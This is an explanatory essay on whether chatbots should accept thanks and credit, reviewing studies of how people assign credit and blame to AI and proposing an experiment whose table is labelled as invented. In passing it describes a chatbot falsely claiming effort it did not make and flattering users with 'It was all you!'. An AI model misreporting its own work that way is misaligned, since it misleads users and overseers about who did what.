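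Moral credit praises an agent for having done well by its own choice, not just for the result. It is close to gratitude in Strawson's sense, which responds to someone's good will. Magnus and colleagues wrote about apologies, but their argument would also rule out a chatbot accepting moral credit, since they think chatbots are the wrong kind of agent to stand in moral relations. They allow that a user might sometimes meaningfully apologize to a chatbot that couldn't meaningfully apologize back. Similarly, the buyer's thanks could be sincere even if the chatbot can't fully accept them.

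Philosophers who think an unconscious system could have regard for others may be less strict. But if the chatbot had produced the tip at the first attempt, its claim that it "kept looking" would be false on any view of machine minds. A model doesn't need to settle the philosophical question to avoid describing efforts it didn't make.

### How much credit people give AI

People give AI systems credit even when they regard them as tools. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as a car with priority approached. The driver's AI assistant could only give warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. It was active in some versions and inactive in others, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the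 assistant were responsible.

| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility when active, compared with inactive | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
| Driver's responsibility when the AI was active, compared with inactive | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| Driver compared with the active AI | Driver 68 points higher | No significant difference |

Participants rated the active assistant's responsibility 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed, while their rating of the driver's responsibility barely changed. Ratings of praise and blame followed a similar pattern. Participants called the assistant a tool in every version, and it made no difference whether it spoke or vibrated, so an AI evidently doesn't have to sound human to get credit.

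In a follow-up study, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning device instead of an AI. They held the device no more responsible when it was active. The driver's average responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, although the drop was not significant in the main analysis. The evidence that people hold an AI responsible but not an ordinary device is therefore stronger than the evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility.

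Longin and colleagues suggest that people may treat AI advisers like human ones, who also tend to get more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. But participants may also have been reasoning sensibly, because a warning that prevents a crash has clearly helped, while one that fails to prevent a crash hasn't necessarily made it more likely. The researchers also ran the crash and no-crash versions as separate stages instead of randomly assigning participants to one or the other.

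Getting credit for a result differs from gaining trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed the problem at first. The adviser then caught it by checking a rule book, asking an AI to check the schedule, or receiving an automatic warning from an AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

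Participants trusted the adviser less when the adviser made a mistake. Without an AI, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 with no mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser used the AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. But participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught a mistake than when there was none to catch, so seeing the AI correct a mistake did not shift trust from the adviser to the AI.

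The study can't show whether credit shifted to the AI, because the researchers asked about trust instead. A participant could have given the AI all the credit for catching the mistake without changing their mind about how reliable it was. The AI was also right every time it intervened and gave no reasons or level of confidence, so participants had little to judge it by. Only 109 participants rated the AI, so the study could have missed a small gain in trust.

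### Less credit, as much blame

People may get less credit for using AI well than blame for using it badly. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that a person has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, while carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. A language model reduces the effort and talent a person needs, but using one doesn't excuse carelessness. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay deserves little credit for its good arguments but full blame for its invented references.

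Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. Their 1,802 participants in four countries read about Robin, who wrote a blog post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's own past writing. Robin quickly skimmed the post and published it, and it either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how each kind of AI changed the ratings compared with no AI, with significant changes in bold.

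| Country | Credit, standard AI | Credit, personalised AI | Blame, standard AI | Blame, personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI version in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one. Some explained that the personalised model drew on work Robin had already done. That distinction seems reasonable, although the small drops in the table don't prove that users lose no credit when they use a personalised model.

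The results fit the argument well, at least for users who barely read what they publish. A user who spent a week correcting and rewriting the post might keep much more of the credit. Participants also rated only Robin, so the credit Robin lost may have gone to the AI, its developer or nobody.

Earp and colleagues point out that the asymmetry could discourage people from admitting that they used AI. This would be bad for oversight, because readers who don't know a model wrote a post are less likely to check it for the mistakes models make. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) offers a better basis for accountability than how much work a person did. It recommends looking at the role the AI played and at which judgments need a clear human owner. In Robin's case, the judgment that needed an owner was the decision to publish after a quick skim.

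### Whether declining credit gives any back to the user

If the chatbot told the shoe buyer, "I'm only a tool, so the credit is all yours," it might seem to give back an achievement that AI had taken away. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worry that automation will produce good results that no worker can claim as an achievement. They call this an achievement gap, the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap. They judge an achievement by four criteria, which the table applies to two ways of getting the refund.

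| What matters | The buyer writes the letter | The chatbot writes the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | A refund | The same refund |
| The person's contribution, as opposed to luck | Chose the arguments and wrote them down | Asked for a letter and sent it |
| Cost to the person | An hour's work | A minute's work |
| Whether the person acted voluntarily | Yes | Yes |

Nothing in the table changes when the chatbot declines credit. The buyer's achievement depends on whether they wrote the letter or only sent it, not on what the chatbot says. The credit doesn't automatically pass to the developer either. Danaher and Nyholm note that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made moves that surprised even its designers, who therefore couldn't claim those moves as their own.

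Critics dispute how much achievement is lost to automation. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it causes an overall loss of achievement. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts the threat to achievement but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities. This dispute doesn't affect the buyer's case, because most people who want a refund would willingly give up the achievement of writing the letter.

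A refusal could still correct users' mistaken views of who did what, which do seem to occur. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces whether the user or the model introduced each requirement, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. In 638 real conversations, people accounted for 75–89% of the contributions that shaped the goals, but the models had more influence on the details. When ten users saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that users need an accurate account of who did what more than they need the chatbot to be modest.

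A chatbot can also leave more of the work to users, so that they can take credit for it. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a language model later in a brainstorm gave themselves more credit and the model less. One said the AI's ideas were "elaborations on ideas that I had already listed". A writing assistant for students could therefore ask for their ideas before offering its own. This would probably annoy someone who wants help buying shoes.

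The closest evidence about declining credit comes from art. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. The art collective behind it, Obvious, had told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Obvious received all the money, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code the collective had apparently adapted.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether such language matters. Participants read about an AI artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. Some read a description of the AI as a tool used by an artist, and others read a description of it as an artist. Compared with the second group, the first held the human artist more responsible, and the AI and the technologist who created it less responsible. They also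 gave the human artist a larger share of the $400,000 award or fine, and the technologist a smaller one.

So a chatbot that says "I'm only a tool" might well increase the credit people give the user. But Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether the result was good or bad, so the same words might also shift blame from the developer to the user. A chatbot that said this after every success could make it easier for its maker to blame users for its failures. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers wrote the descriptions, not the AI. The two stories also differed in what the AI did, not only in how they described it.

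### For and against refusing credit

Refusing credit might discourage undue trust. A buyer who believes the chatbot "saved" them out of concern may expect it to look out for them next time, though they have learned only that one tip worked. A refusal could also remind the buyer that their own letter mattered and that someone at the shop was generous.

But a modest reply can also flatter. "It was all you!" praises the user, and it is false if the chatbot wrote the letter. The users Cheng and colleagues studied trusted an AI more when it approved of what they had done, so a chatbot that gave users all the credit might gain their trust.

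Always refusing thanks and credit can also hide what the system did. If a chatbot designed most of a student's experiment and then says it only helped with the wording, the student may not realise how much they still need to learn or check. A teacher who reads the conversation could be misled too. Most people who say "thanks" also don't want a lecture on whether machines have agency. A user who gets one each time may stop thanking the chatbot. This does little harm, but the user may also stop reading its replies closely, which could be more harmful.

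It therefore makes sense for a model to accept thanks briefly, accept praise for a result only to the extent that it has evidence that the result is good, and not claim moral credit. It should say who did what when that affects what the user does next. The shoe buyer's chatbot could write, "You're welcome! The shop made an exception for you, so check its returns page before you buy there again." It could wait to discuss whether it had really cared until the buyer asked.

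### How to test a model that declines credit

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a model itself declines credit. An experiment could have people solve ten problems with a chatbot, while researchers control how many of the solutions come from the chatbot. At the end, the chatbot would make one of several comments on the result, chosen at random. It would comment whether or not participants thanked it, because few users type thanks and waiting for them to do so would leave too few participants to study.

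Participants would then say what share of the credit the chatbot deserved. The results in this table are invented.

| Solutions that came from the chatbot | Credit after "Well done, we're finished" | Credit after "The credit is all yours" | Credit after an accurate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 7 of 10 | 50% | 30% | 65% |

The refusal lowers the chatbot's credit by 20 points in both rows. When the chatbot supplied two solutions, this makes participants' ratings more accurate, from 30 points too high to 10 points too high. When the chatbot supplied seven, the ratings become less accurate, going from 20 points too low to 40 points too low. Researchers who measured only whether the refusal reduced the AI's credit would count it as a success in both cases.

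Another group could read a message in which the chatbot claims moral credit, such as "I really wanted you to succeed." All participants would then answer new questions with the help of the chatbot's advice, some of it bad, as in a calibration test of apologies. If people who had read the claim followed more of the bad advice, developers would have a practical reason to train models not to claim moral credit.

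The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a task that goes badly because of the chatbot's mistakes, and ask participants to rate separately how much they blame themselves, the chatbot and the developer. If participants also had a button for reporting the mistakes, the researchers could see whether those who had just read "I'm only a tool" blamed themselves and kept quiet, or complained to the developer.
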